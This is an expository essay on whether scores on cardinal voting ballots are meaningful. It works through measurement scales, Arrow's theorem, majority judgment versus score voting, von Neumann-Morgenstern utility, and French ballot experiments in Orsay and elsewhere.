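# Do the Scores on a Cardinal Ballot Mean Anything? Voting and von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility

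## Score ballots and scales of measurement

Under a cardinal voting method, each voter gives every candidate a number or a grade. Most of these methods add or average the numbers, and the candidate with the highest result wins. Supporters like them because voters can express how much better one candidate is than another, which they can't do with a plain ranking. Critics answer that nobody has agreed on what a 7 means, so sums of these numbers are meaningless, as are comparisons of voting methods that rely on them. Defenders often cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that a person's choices between gambles can determine how large one difference in utility is relative to another. Applying this theorem to ballots takes several more steps, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing the counting rules and a little measurement theory.

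### Ballots and counting rules

A ranked ballot records a voter's order of the candidates, perhaps with ties. A cardinal ballot records a numerical score or a grade for each candidate. Anyone can read a ranking off a cardinal ballot, but can't recover the scores from a ranking, because a voter who ranks A above B might have scored them 10 and 9, or 10 and 0.

Score voting, also known as range voting, elects the candidate with the highest total or average score. In the formal version in Hillinger (2005), *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, each voter i gives candidate j a score s(i, j) between a fixed minimum and maximum, and the candidate with the largest total, s(1, j) + … + s(n, j), wins. Approval voting is the special case in which the only scores are 0 and 1, and voters can give a 1 to as many candidates as they like. Plurality voting also uses 0 and 1, but each voter can give a 1 to only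 one candidate. Hillinger objects to such restrictions and reports knowing of no argument in the literature against letting voters give any permitted score to any candidate.

Majority judgment, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki devised, uses a cardinal ballot but doesn't add up the scores. Voters grade the candidates, say from A to E, and the candidate with the highest median grade wins, with a further rule for ties. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, five voters give a candidate A, B, B, E and E, so the median is B.

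The Borda count is an ordinal method, although it adds up points. Voters rank the candidates, and the rule converts each rank into a fixed number of points. With four candidates, a first place earns 4 points, a second place 3, a third 2 and a last place 1, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Candidates ranked next to each other are therefore always one point apart on a ballot, however strongly the voter prefers one to the other.

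### What a scale allows

In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and ended in disagreement. One member held that a law about the intensity of sensations is meaningless until someone defines what it means to add them. The complaint against score voting is nearly the same objection, applied to support for a candidate. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed resolving the dispute by asking how far one can change the numbers on a scale while it still serves its purpose.

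On an ordinal scale, changing the numbers loses no information as long as their order stays the same. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. If we use 1, 2 and 3 only to rank three minerals by hardness, we could equally use 1, 50 and 51.

An interval scale permits far fewer changes. Each value x can be replaced only by a·x + b, with a greater than 0. This is called a positive affine transformation, and it changes only the zero and the unit. It preserves ratios of differences but not, in general, ratios of the values themselves. For example, Celsius and Fahrenheit are both interval scales of temperature, related by F = 1.8C + 32. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The step from 20°C to 40°C is twice the step from 10°C to 20°C, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit (36 degrees against 18). But 20°C is not "twice as hot" as 10°C,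 since 68 is not twice 50.

Comparing quantities by ratio requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero and can be rescaled only by multiplying by a positive constant. Length and weight are on ratio scales, and so is temperature measured from absolute zero.

Stevens then applied the same test to statistics. A statistic suits a scale if it remains valid under every change that the scale allows. The item at the median stays at the median under any order-preserving change. The item at the mean stays at the mean only under changes of the form a·x + b, so taking a mean requires at least an interval scale. Psychologists average ordinal data all the time anyway, often with fruitful results, and Stevens thought that banning the practice would probably do no good. The averages are wrong only to the extent that the intervals are unequal. Others reject the scheme as a guide to data analysis. Velleman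 and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* complains that its users have never dealt with the classical criticisms. A researcher can live with an average that is slightly off, but in a close election a slight change in spacing can decide the result.

### One election, two winners

Suppose three voters score three candidates from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
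| Voter 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 22 | 5 |

B wins 22 to 20. If the first two voters give B a 3 instead of a 6, B's total drops to 16 and A wins, even though nobody's ranking has changed. The first two voters still put A first, B second and C last, and the third still prefers B to C and C to A.

So the result depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. If the first two voters both give B the score b, B's total is 2b + 10 against A's 20, so B wins if b is above 5 and loses if it is below. The winner therefore depends on whether those two voters place B nearer to their favourite or to the candidate they like least. The Borda count does not record this. It treats the middle candidate as exactly halfway, and (with 3, 2 and 1 points) A and B tie at 7 points each. Approval voting records it crudely. If the first two voters approve of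 B as well as A, B wins by 3 to 2; if they approve of A alone, A wins by 2 to 1.

The same ballots show why a total needs more than an ordinal scale. Doubling every score and adding 1 changes the totals to 43 for A and 47 for B. B still wins, as it would if any other positive affine transformation were applied to all the scores. Squaring every original score and dividing by 10 keeps the scale from 0 to 10 and preserves the order of the scores on every ballot. The 10s and 0s stay the same, but each 6 becomes 3.6, and A now wins by 20 to 17.2. If the scores convey only order, there is no reason to prefer the original numbers to the transformed ones, and so no reason to prefer B to A.

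A median rule doesn't have this problem. A's median score is 10 and B's is 6, or 3.6 after the squaring, so A wins both times.

### Arrow's theorem and why cardinal ballots fall outside it

Anyone who proposes a voting method sooner or later hears about the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 published a theorem about turning individual rankings into a group ranking. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), one can put Arrow's five conditions in plain words like this:

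- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Its output is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- There is no single voter whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every case.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how the voters order A and B, and not on where they place C. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

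The theorem is that with three or more candidates, no rule meets all five.

Majority voting between pairs of candidates can produce a cycle. If one voter has the order ABC, another BCA and another CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Borda count never cycles, but it violates independence. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates ABCD and two others rank them BACD. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 and A wins, although all three voters order A and B as before.

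Cardinal ballots fall outside the theorem because a rule in Arrow's framework takes only a list of rankings as its input, so identical rankings must lead to identical results. Score voting doesn't fit this framework, since it elected B on one set of ballots above and A on another with the same rankings. Arrow chose the restriction to rankings deliberately because he thought utility numbers lacked meaning for this purpose. The five conditions can be restated for ballots with grades, though, so that independence requires the order of A and B to depend only on their grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that ranking candidates by their median grade then meets all five when the number of voters is odd. Ranking them by total score does too. In a 2012 interview, Arrow conceded that having voters call candidates good or bad, and not only rank them, was "not included in my theorem".

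The escape is real, but it assumes that voters don't rescale their scores when the set of candidates changes. Arrow had considered adding up utilities and offered a counterexample, which Hillinger reproduces. Two people value x at 1, y at 0.9 and z at 0; a third values y at 1, x at 0.5 and z at 0. By total, y beats x by 2.8 to 2.5. If z, which all three like least, is removed and each person's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 again, the first two have x at 1 and y at 0, the third has the reverse, and x wins by 2 to 1. Hillinger replies that a voter who measures candidates against an independent scale has no reason to change y's score when z drops out. That seems right about the counting rule, which uses only the scores it is given. It doesn't settle what happens in an election, because some voters may well rescale their scores to fit whoever is running.

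### What it would take for a score to mean something

People who argue about cardinal ballots often confuse three questions: whether a score means something for one voter, whether it means the same thing for two voters, and whether the ballot reports it. The small election above is enough to show that these questions have separate answers.

Suppose a voter gives A 10, B 6 and C 0. Is there any fact about this voter that makes 6 right and 3 wrong? If the scores form an interval scale, a 6 means that the gap between C and B is one and a half times the gap between B and A, while a 3 would mean that it is three sevenths of that gap. If the voter's preferences are only an order, both ballots are equally accurate, as is any other that puts A first and C last. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem bears on this question because it ties such ratios to choices the voter could make.

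Even if it succeeds and every voter's gaps are definite, there is still a problem in comparing one voter with another. The third voter's 10, 5 and 0 for B, C and A could just as well have been 5, 2.5 and 0, since halving the numbers preserves every ratio of gaps. But the halving lowers B's total from 22 to 17, and A wins. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its treatment of welfare comparisons, adding makes sense only if everyone's scores use the same unit. The zero points may differ, because adding a constant to all of one voter's scores raises every candidate's total by the same amount. The economist Amartya Sen proved that if each person's utilities are cardinal but cannot be compared between people, Arrow's impossibility returns.

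Using medians removes the need for equal intervals, but voters must still use the scale in the same way. Suppose the first voter grades generously, giving A 10 and B 9, and the second grades severely, giving A 3 and B 2. Both give C 0, and the third voter's ballot is unchanged. Every voter's ranking is the same as in the original election, but B's median is now 9 and A's is 3, so B wins instead of A. Balinski and Laraki therefore insist that voters share a common language of grades. If one voter's "good" may mean the same as another's "poor", the grades carry no more usable information than the rankings.

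Even when a score means the same thing to everyone, voters may not report their scores honestly. Suppose all three voters share a scale and the first two place B at 6. If one of them writes 3 instead, B's total is 19 and A wins by a point, which that voter prefers to the honest result. Jean-Charles de Borda faced the same complaint about the Borda count in the eighteenth century and reportedly answered that the scheme was meant for honest people. Balinski and Laraki proved that using the median removes the incentive to misreport for voters who want the collective grade to be as close as possible to their own. They also acknowledged that the incentive can return when voters care about who wins, as most voters in a political election presumably do.

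## The objection that scores have no agreed meaning

Economists called comparisons of utility meaningless long before anyone campaigned for score voting. In 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that nobody can compare the satisfactions of two people, because introspection can't show one person what is going on in another's mind. Arrow based his 1951 theorem on this view. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) quotes a passage in which Arrow wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" and denied that measuring one person's utility would tell us anything about welfare.

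Arrow's remark about measurability goes further than the one about comparison. He thought that even if someone could measure a single person's utility, including utility derived from gambles, the result would not help in judging what is good for a group. He explained his reasoning in 1967. We can observe which of two things a person chooses, so we can observe an ordering. In the theory of consumer demand, numbers beyond the ordering explained nothing extra, and Arrow concluded that economists should drop them.

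List turns the charge of meaninglessness into a test. A statement about utility is meaningful only if it holds under all the ways of assigning utilities to people that fit the evidence equally well. "Ann gains twice as much as Bob" fails if halving all of Ann's numbers and leaving Bob's alone would fit the evidence just as well.

This test applies to utilities, but a score is a mark on a ballot. Arrow's objection therefore applies to people who add up scores to measure how much good a candidate would do, and less to people who regard a score simply as a vote. Some economists also reject the premise of the objection. Cramton's *Beyond the myths of social choice* summarises a paper by the economist David Pearce, who traces the profession's ideas about meaninglessness and measurability to misguided attempts to imitate the physical sciences.

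### Numbers that nobody has defined

Balinski and Laraki object to the ballot itself. In 2011 they asked whether it is reasonable to use numerical scales in voting, and answered with "a resounding no". Warren Smith, a mathematician who campaigns for score voting, quotes their argument and answers it paragraph by paragraph in *"Measurement theory" and its mis-application to attack Range Voting* (2013).

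Balinski and Laraki give the example of a French ballot on which voters graded each of twelve candidates 0, 1 or 2. Voters were told that 2 was the best grade and that the highest total would win, but not how good a candidate had to be to deserve a 2. Balinski and Laraki think that voters without this guidance compare the candidates with one another and vote tactically, so the numbers have real meaning only in their strategic use. They also expect different voters to use the numbers differently, so that an 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 could mean excellent to one voter and middling to another.

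Even a scale that everybody understands may have unequal steps. French schools mark from 0 to 20, but according to Balinski and Laraki, an 18 in philosophy or literature is unheard of. In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (2007), they had already given the reason, which is that one more point near the top of a scale often represents a much greater improvement than one in the middle. The step from 98 to 99 might be worth five times as much as the step from 75 to 76. If so, a total that counts every point equally gives too little weight to differences between very good candidates.

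That is a fair worry about adding grades, but the 2011 version adds a weaker one. Balinski and Laraki held that the distribution of grades shows whether a scale has equal intervals, and that the scale loses its equal intervals when candidates drop out, because the distribution of the remaining grades changes. Under Stevens's definition of an interval scale, how often a value occurs is irrelevant. Paris has far more days at 15°C than at 35°C, but a degree is the same size at both temperatures. Rare top marks are evidence of unequal steps only if we have some independent idea of how good the work was.

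Much of the case against numbers is a case against adding them. Labels and counting rules are separate choices, since one can take the median of numbers, or convert "good" and "excellent" into points and average those. Balinski and Laraki themselves allowed in 2007 for a common language made of numbers, and suggested the French 0 to 20 scale as a possibility for a presidential election. They need voters to know already how to use the scale, whether it consists of words or numbers.

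The choice between the average and the median also affects how voters can manipulate the result. Suppose three voters give a candidate 3, 5 and 8. Each can raise or lower the average, which makes six ways to manipulate it. With the median, the voter who gave 8 can only lower the result, the voter who gave 3 can only raise it, and the voter who gave 5 can do either, which makes four. Balinski and Laraki prove that with n voters the maximum number of ways is 2n for the average and n + 1 for the median, and that no rule of the kind they consider has a lower maximum than n + 1. This holds whether the ballots use words or numbers.

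### A common language of grades

Balinski and Laraki propose a vocabulary of grades that all voters share. The result then shouldn't depend on which numbers represent the grades. The median meets this requirement but the total doesn't, as squaring the scores in the three-voter election showed. Balinski and Laraki prove that, in the class of rules they consider, only those that pick the grade in a fixed position, such as the highest, the third highest or the median, meet it for every order-preserving change of numbers.

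A companion theorem shows that if each voter may translate the grades differently, no rule in the class qualifies, including the median, and Arrow's impossibility result applies again. Majority judgment therefore depends on the shared vocabulary as much as score voting depends on equal steps. Yet Balinski and Laraki write that how to define such a vocabulary in general "remains an open question", and they expect the choice of words to change how people vote.

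An example from Laraki (2022), in *Electoral reform*, shows how much work the shared vocabulary does. The voters fall into four groups:

| Share of voters | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Excellent | Acceptable |
| 30% | Excellent | Inadequate |
| 36% | Acceptable | Excellent |
| 24% | Inadequate | Acceptable |

A gets more Excellents than B (40% against 36%) and fewer Inadequates (24% against 30%). Laraki calls A clearly better, although 60% of the voters prefer B. But that judgment depends on comparing one group's Excellents with another's. If A's admirers give that grade freely and B's admirers reserve it for once-in-a-generation candidates, the counts don't show that A is better, and the 60% have a good case for electing B.

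Balinski and Laraki also deny that grades report what voters want. A grade, they write, has "strictly nothing to do with a utility". They compare voters to a wine judge, who may dislike a wine and still grade it highly for its merits. Voters, they think, may likewise express what they believe is right. The argument from gambles therefore does not apply to majority judgment, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers represent preferences, and a voter could sincerely grade a candidate Excellent while hoping that the candidate loses. But if a score is supposed to report a preference, the criticism that it measures merit poorly does not count against it.

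Something like utility does enter one of their theorems. If a voter's discontent is the distance between the voter's grade and the final grade, and all voters measure distance the same way, then the median minimises total discontent. With grades of 2, 4 and 9, total discontent is 7 if the final grade is the median, 4, and 8 if it is the mean, 5. So they would choose the median even if the steps between grades were equal. The argument may suit a jury that has to agree on a medal. But voters in an election presumably care more about who takes office than about a candidate's final grade, and the theorem doesn't cover who takes office.

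### Words against numbers

Smith's shortest reply is that words have the same problem. A candidate whom one voter calls "bien" may be a 90 to another voter and a 60 to a third. Smith, who is not a native French speaker, thought "assez bien" and "passable" meant the same thing and found some support in dictionaries, though majority judgment treats them as different grades. Market researchers have also found that different groups of people understand phrases such as "slightly poor" differently. By contrast, Smith argues, everybody in every culture agrees that 3 is more than 2.

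Voters agree on the order of the scores, just as they agree that Excellent is above Good, but Balinski and Laraki complained that voters don't know how good a candidate must be to get a 3. After consulting several French speakers, Smith conceded that they generally place "assez bien" above "passable". This is some evidence that people who share a language share a vocabulary of grades, even if outsiders have trouble with it.

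Smith circulated *Balinski & Laraki's "measurement theory" attack on average-based range voting* (2013) among voting reformers, and not all of them preferred numbers. Andy Jennings replied that a scale has more meaning the more easily voters can turn their private evaluations into grades. Jennings's own evaluations are verbal, such as agreeing with most of a candidate's positions, and are easier to convert into Excellent or Fair than into a number from 0 to 100. Jennings allowed that other people may think in numbers and said a survey would be better than introspection.

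Jennings also listed ways to define the numbers. One is to score legislators by the percentage of their votes that match how the voter would have voted. A ballot with that instruction would answer the complaint that nobody has defined the numbers, but the scores need not reflect the strength of anyone's preference. A legislator who agrees with a voter on nine procedural questions and disagrees about going to war would get 90%, which may be nothing like how the voter feels about the legislator.

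The dispute over approval voting is similar. Balinski and Laraki object that its result depends on where voters draw the line between approval and disapproval. In their 2007 experiment in Orsay, François Bayrou would have won if approval had meant a grade of "assez bien" or better, and Nicolas Sarkozy would have won if it had meant "bien" or better. Smith answers that approval voting is majority judgment with two grades, so the longer scale has the same problem at each boundary between grades. Balinski and Laraki had pointed out the equivalence themselves in 2007. They can still argue that two grades are too few to separate all the candidates whom voters want to tell apart, but that is a reason to use more grades, not a reason to prefer words to numbers.

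### What the counting rule can supply

Smith's main, more radical reply is that a vote doesn't have to measure anything. A voting method turns ballots into a winner, and the meaning of a mark is its effect on the result. In 2011 Smith illustrated this with a ballot on which the voter names one candidate. Nobody can interpret that ballot without knowing the voting rule, because naming a candidate helps them under plurality, where the candidate named most often wins, and hurts them under anti-plurality, where the candidate named least often wins.

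Abd ul-Rahman Lomax, replying to Smith, imagined an election in which voters put weights into baskets, up to a fixed number for each candidate. It would be odd to ask what one weight means beyond its effect on the scales.

Balinski and Laraki complain that numbers have no meaning apart from their strategic use. Smith agrees but sees nothing wrong with that, and finds a contradiction in their position. If a score's only meaning is its use in the count, relabelling 0, 1 and 2 as −1, 0 and 1 should make no difference. Yet Balinski and Laraki predict that voters would behave differently, and a later experiment confirmed their prediction. Smith attributes this to the "psychological baggage" that people attach to labels on top of the meaning the rule supplies. But that explanation is a problem for Smith too, because it means voters are going by something besides the rule. Smith even wants the baggage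 to match the rule as closely as possible, and so concedes that it matters what voters think a score means.

In 2011 a critic named Lundell argued that Arrow would hardly deny that a score has a function in the count, but that this doesn't mean the score measures utility. Knowing the counting rule isn't enough to tell voters how to mark the ballot, because they first have to know what they want from the election. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, what makes scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 honest and scores of 1, 0.7 and 0 dishonest?

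A small calculation supports Lundell. Suppose one more point for B has a chance p of making B win instead of A, and a chance q of making B win instead of C. For a voter whose utilities for A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0, the extra point is worth 6q − 4p. If p and q are equal, this is positive, and it stays positive for every further point as long as the chances stay about the same, so the voter should give B a 10. If p is twice q, the value is negative and the voter should give B a 0. This voter has no reason under the counting rule to give B a 6. Someone who knows the rule knows what a point does, but must already have some idea of the gaps between the candidates to tell whether the point is worth giving.

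In the reply to Lundell, the meaning of a score no longer comes from the counting rule alone but also depends on the gambles of von Neumann and Morgenstern. A score of 0.7 for B is honest if the voter is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Smith and Forest Simmons had devised a method called double range voting to reward voters for reporting honest scores in this sense.

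People in this dispute use "meaning" in at least three senses. A score has a role in the count, like a weight in a basket. It may also have a conventional meaning, if voters have learned to use "good", or 14 out of 20, for roughly the same quality. And it may be a measurement, if some fact about the voter makes one spacing of the scores right and another wrong. Smith relies on the role in the count, and Balinski and Laraki rely on convention. Arrow wanted measurement and thought it couldn't be obtained. Much of the argument fails to address the views it is aimed at, because a score can easily have one kind of meaning without the others, just as the weights in the baskets have a definite role but measure nothing.

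Convention may do more to make people's utilities comparable than economists tend to allow. List likens comparing utilities to translating between languages. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that evidence about how people speak never singles out one correct scheme for translating between two languages. People translate anyway, because long-standing conventions give them a non-arbitrary way to choose a scheme. List argues that conventions may likewise let us compare people's utilities, even though the evidence alone doesn't determine the comparisons. This supports the idea of a common language of grades, but voters can't rely on a convention for grades until one exists.

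Campaigners for score voting sometimes switch between these meanings. The Center for Range Voting's *What is a "vote"?* defines a vote as an expression of opinion and recommends scores because they convey how intense a preference is, as when a voter gives Alice 100, Bob 90 and Hitler 0. Smith's essay, on the same website, says that voting is "an exercise of power, not a sentiment". One can hold both views, but each has a drawback. If giving scores is only an exercise of power, Arrow can't object that the totals are meaningless, but supporters can't claim that the winner is the candidate whom voters value most in total. Supporters can make that claim if scores express intensity, but then they have to answer Arrow's objection.

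Smith tries to derive measurement from the voting rule. In score voting, two votes of 5 have the same effect as one 10 and one 0, so the midpoint between two scores has a meaning. Smith calls this a "range scale" and argues that Stevens overlooked this type of scale. Smith models it on probability, which runs from 0 to 1 and can't be rescaled freely. If we use each of two random procedures half the time, the chance of a given result is midway between its chances under the two procedures.

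Smith is right that probability doesn't fit neatly into Stevens's four types. But averaging probabilities makes sense because we can mix the procedures they describe. Smith's argument for averaging scores is circular. It relies on the fact that the rule adds them, when the question was whether it should. Fixing the ends of the scale doesn't help, because squaring the scores and dividing by 10 kept 0 and 10 fixed but changed the winner of the three-voter election. The argument would also justify the Borda count, in which two second places among three candidates have the same effect as a first place and a last.

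A stronger objection to majority judgment is that an honest vote can backfire. Suppose three voters give A the grades 5, 5 and 6, and B the grades 4, 4 and 7. A wins with a median of 5 against 4. Two more voters then give A 10 and B 9. The medians rise to 6 for A and 7 for B, so B wins, and the two new voters would have done better to stay at home. Under score voting, their ballots add 20 to A's total and 18 to B's, which can only help A against B. Smith concludes that scores in a summed count have more meaning than grades under majority judgment. Laraki replies, without denying the defect, that the same thing can happen under every method that always elects a candidate who beats each rival head to head, and that it is rare in practice. The example shows how ballots affect the result, but it doesn't settle whether the 10 and the 9 measured anything.

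### Rankings under the same scrutiny

In 2011 Smith also argued that if strategic voting makes scores meaningless, it makes rankings meaningless too. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three candidates can win, and no single voter dictates the result, then in some election some voter gets a better result by submitting a false ranking. In the earlier Borda count example, a voter with the true order ABCD moved B from second place to last, which changed the winner from B to A, whom this voter prefers. Anyone who took that ballot at face value would wrongly conclude that the voter thinks B is the worst candidate.

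Score ballots are vulnerable to strategy too. A more general result by Gibbard implies that no reasonable deterministic method with three or more possible winners gives every voter a ballot that is best whatever the others do. Smith acknowledged that with four candidates a score voter's best ballot may even put candidates in the wrong order, though with three it need not. So the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem removes one reason to prefer rankings.

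Arrow has another reply. The voter who moved B to last place misreported a preference, and we could show this by offering that voter a choice between B and D alone and seeing B chosen. A ranking can be false because the voter has a true ranking to compare it with, as everyone in the dispute accepts. Lundell was asking whether the voter also has a true set of scores, and pointing out that rankings can be false doesn't answer that.

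Forest Simmons made a more direct comparison with the Borda count. With ten candidates and scores from 0 to 9, a voter who finds scoring difficult can rank the candidates and subtract each rank from 10, which gives 9 to the first, 8 to the second and so on down to 0. If all voters do this, score voting becomes the Borda count. A Borda ballot is therefore a score ballot with the spacing fixed in advance. Simmons wondered why Arrow would worry about the numbers on one ballot and not on the other.

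This is hard for supporters of the Borda count to answer. Their best defence may be Laplace's, which Balinski and Laraki report. It supposes that each voter would like to give every candidate a score between 0 and R, but that we know only the ranking. If each score is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, independently of the others, the expected scores are evenly spaced. With three candidates they are R/4, R/2 and 3R/4, and Borda points are proportional to them. So the Borda count is a reasonable guess at scores that nobody has written down. But this defence assumes that the scores exist, and if voters can write them down, there is no need to guess.

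The comparison doesn't work against Arrow, who accepted rankings as ballots but didn't endorse the Borda count's way of using them. The Borda count spaces ranks evenly, so the position of other candidates can affect the order of A and B, which Arrow's independence condition forbids. Simmons shows that someone who objects to numerical spacing should also object to the Borda count, but Arrow's condition already rules it out.

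Laraki defends grades by questioning the meaning of rankings. Two voters who rank a candidate first may have vastly different opinions of that candidate, from excellent to mediocre, so two Excellents have more in common than two first places. This seems plausible, at least among voters who speak the same language. A first place does have the advantage of an exact meaning: the voter prefers this candidate to all the others on the ballot. It doesn't show how good the voter thinks the candidate is, but Arrow's framework doesn't require that information.

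### Arrow's later remarks

Arrow grew friendlier to cardinal ballots in old age. In The Center for Election Science's 2012 *Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*, he was "a little inclined to think" that score systems with "maybe three or four classes" are "probably the best", despite earlier remarks about manipulation. He added that Balinski's studies in France seemed to give such methods some support. When the interviewer pointed out that approval voting is a cardinal system rather than a ranking system, Arrow replied that this "in effect implies more information", as quoted in Electowiki's *Arrow's impossibility theorem*.

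Supporters of score voting have made Arrow's remark sound more definite. According to the Center for Range Voting's *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem*, Arrow believed that range voting with 3 or 4 levels was probably the best system for electing a single winner. But Arrow said he was "a little inclined to think" this, and he spoke of "score systems" rather than range voting, which averages the scores. He described sorting candidates into classes without specifying how to count them, and the method that Balinski championed uses medians.

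Arrow did not retract his 1951 claim in these remarks either. One can hold that a ballot with three or four classes carries more information than a ranking and still deny that anyone can compare one person's utility with another's. Sorting candidates into good, middling and bad requires voters to use those words in roughly the same way, which is closer to sharing a language of grades than to measuring utility. It also avoids the question of how a 6.5 differs from a 6.1.

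## How voters use a score scale in practice

Whether voters understand a scale in the same way is partly a question of fact, and researchers have tested it alongside real elections, mostly in France. A shared understanding can fail because different voters mean different things by the same grade, or because one voter grades the same candidate differently when the labels, the length of the scale or the list of candidates changes.

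### Six grades in Orsay

Balinski and Laraki ran their test on 22 April 2007, during the first round of the French presidential election, in three of the twelve voting precincts of Orsay, a town near Paris. After voting officially, people could fill in a second ballot. Balinski and Laraki (2011), in *Election by Majority Judgment*, report that 1,752 of the 2,360 voters did so and that 1,733 of these ballots were valid. The ballot asked voters to judge "in conscience", all things considered, what kind of president each of the twelve candidates would make. The six grades translate as excellent, very good, good, acceptable, poor and "to reject". All but the last are familiar from French schools. A blank counted as "to reject".

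Balinski and Laraki reasoned that if the grades form a common language, different groups of voters should use any given grade at about the same rate. Voters in the three precincts did so, as shown in the table, which gives the average number of times each grade appeared on a ballot.

| Grade | 1st precinct | 6th precinct | 12th precinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Very good | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
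| Good | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Acceptable | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Poor | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| To reject | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

They also found similar averages in random samples of 50 and 100 ballots, but that would have happened whatever the grades meant. If half the voters graded generously and half severely, each sample would contain roughly half of each. The comparison between precincts is more informative because the precincts differed politically. In the second round, the 1st precinct preferred Nicolas Sarkozy, while the other two preferred Ségolène Royal.

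Even so, voters who use a grade equally often don't necessarily mean the same thing by it. Suppose one voter calls any competent candidate excellent and thinks only one of the twelve is competent. Another reserves the word for great statesmen and thinks one of the twelve is great. Both give one "excellent", but by quite different standards. A simpler explanation for the match between precincts is that the twelve candidates ranged from the far left to the far right, so voters on each side had a few to like and many to reject.

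Balinski and Laraki offer the second round as further evidence. They assumed that each voter would support whichever finalist had the higher grade on that voter's ballot, and split the ties evenly. This predicted 52.3% for Royal in the three precincts, where she got 51.3%. The accuracy of the prediction is good evidence that people filled in the ballots seriously. But the prediction uses only the order of the two finalists' grades on each ballot, so it would be the same even if each voter gave the words a private meaning.

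Many voters did not use the top grade, which is better evidence that the words meant something to them. Only 52% called any candidate "excellent", and 37% went no higher than "very good". A third gave their highest grade to more than one candidate. Voters who were merely ranking the candidates and stretching the result to fill the scale would have called their favourite "excellent". Those who withheld that grade seem to have had some standard that didn't depend on who was running, though not necessarily the same standard.

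The standard voters apply also depends on the question they are asked. Balinski and Laraki cite a poll from March 2007 in which 60% said François Bayrou would be a good president, 59% said so of Sarkozy and 49% of Royal. When the pollsters asked whom people wished to see win, Royal came first with 36%, ahead of Bayrou with 33% and Sarkozy with 29%. So a ballot on merit and a ballot on preference could elect different people even if every voter understood both perfectly.

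### Putting numbers on adjectives

One way to check what the words mean is to ask people how strong each one is. Smith cites a series of such studies, beginning in 1955, when the psychometricians Jones and Thurstone obtained numerical ratings for 51 phrases ranging from "best of all" to "despise". In 1968 Myers and Warner compared different groups of people. Their 25 undergraduates gave "slightly poor" an average of 8.48, and their 25 housewives gave it 5.92. Smith picked this phrase as one of the largest discrepancies among a hundred or more, and the researchers themselves thought the groups agreed surprisingly well. People also disagreed within each group. The standard deviation was nearly 2 in both, so two students picked at random would typically have differed by about two points.

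The polling company YouGov did something similar with 40 words in Britain and the United States, on a scale from 0 ("very negative") to 10 ("very positive"). *How good is “good”?* (2018) reports the results but not the number of respondents. In Britain, "below average" and "above average" were equally far from the midpoint, at 3.38 and 6.62, but "bad" was farther from it than "good". The scores were 2.60 for "bad", 5.09 for "average", 6.92 for "good" and 8.95 for "excellent". The step from bad to average is about a third larger than the step from average to good, so a count that gave one point for each step would misstate the spacing somewhat.

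Mean scores can also hide how far people disagree. "Average" and "not bad" had nearly the same mean in Britain (5.09 and 5.13), but 66% of respondents gave "average" exactly 5, while only 33% gave "not bad" a 5. A ballot designer who wants a common language should care more about how many people choose the same score than about the mean.

Britons scored "abysmal" at 1.21 and Americans at 2.55. The word may be harsher in Britain, or Americans may feel the same about it but avoid the ends of the number scale. The second explanation would fit YouGov's findings that Americans also gave "perfect" only 8.75, against 9.16 in Britain, and that their lowest-scoring word, "very bad", averaged 2.22. These studies measure words with numbers, so they can't separate a difference in what people mean by "abysmal" from a difference in what they mean by 2. This also means they can't show that words are more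 ambiguous than numbers, which is what Smith used them to argue.

### Moving the zero

It's easier to test whether voters with the same opinions give equivalent scores when the labels change. If a score simply reflected a number in the voter's head, everyone who would give a candidate 0 on a 0, 1, 2 scale would give that candidate −1 on a −1, 0, 1 scale. Likewise, a 1 would become a 0, and a 2 would become a 1.

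Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017) tested this in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* ("evaluative voting" is their name for score voting). During the first round of the 2012 presidential election, they invited 4,319 voters at five polling stations, and 2,340 took part. Each participant filled in an approval ballot and a score ballot for the ten candidates. The possible scores were 0, 1 and 2 in Saint-Étienne; −1, 0 and 1 in Louvigny; and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg. With 1 added to each Louvigny score to match the Saint-Étienne scale, the average score was 0.82 in Louvigny and 0.56 in Saint-Étienne.

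Much of that gap could be an artefact, because a blank counted as 0, which is the middle of the −1, 0, 1 scale but the bottom of the 0, 1, 2 scale. The researchers therefore looked only at candidates whom a voter had approved on the other ballot and so had presumably scored. On the −1, 0, 1 scale, 73% of voters gave the top score to every candidate they approved. On the 0, 1, 2 scale, 53% gave the middle score to at least one candidate they approved and the bottom score to none. Voters apparently thought that a candidate they supported should get a positive score, and the −1, 0, 1 scale has only one.

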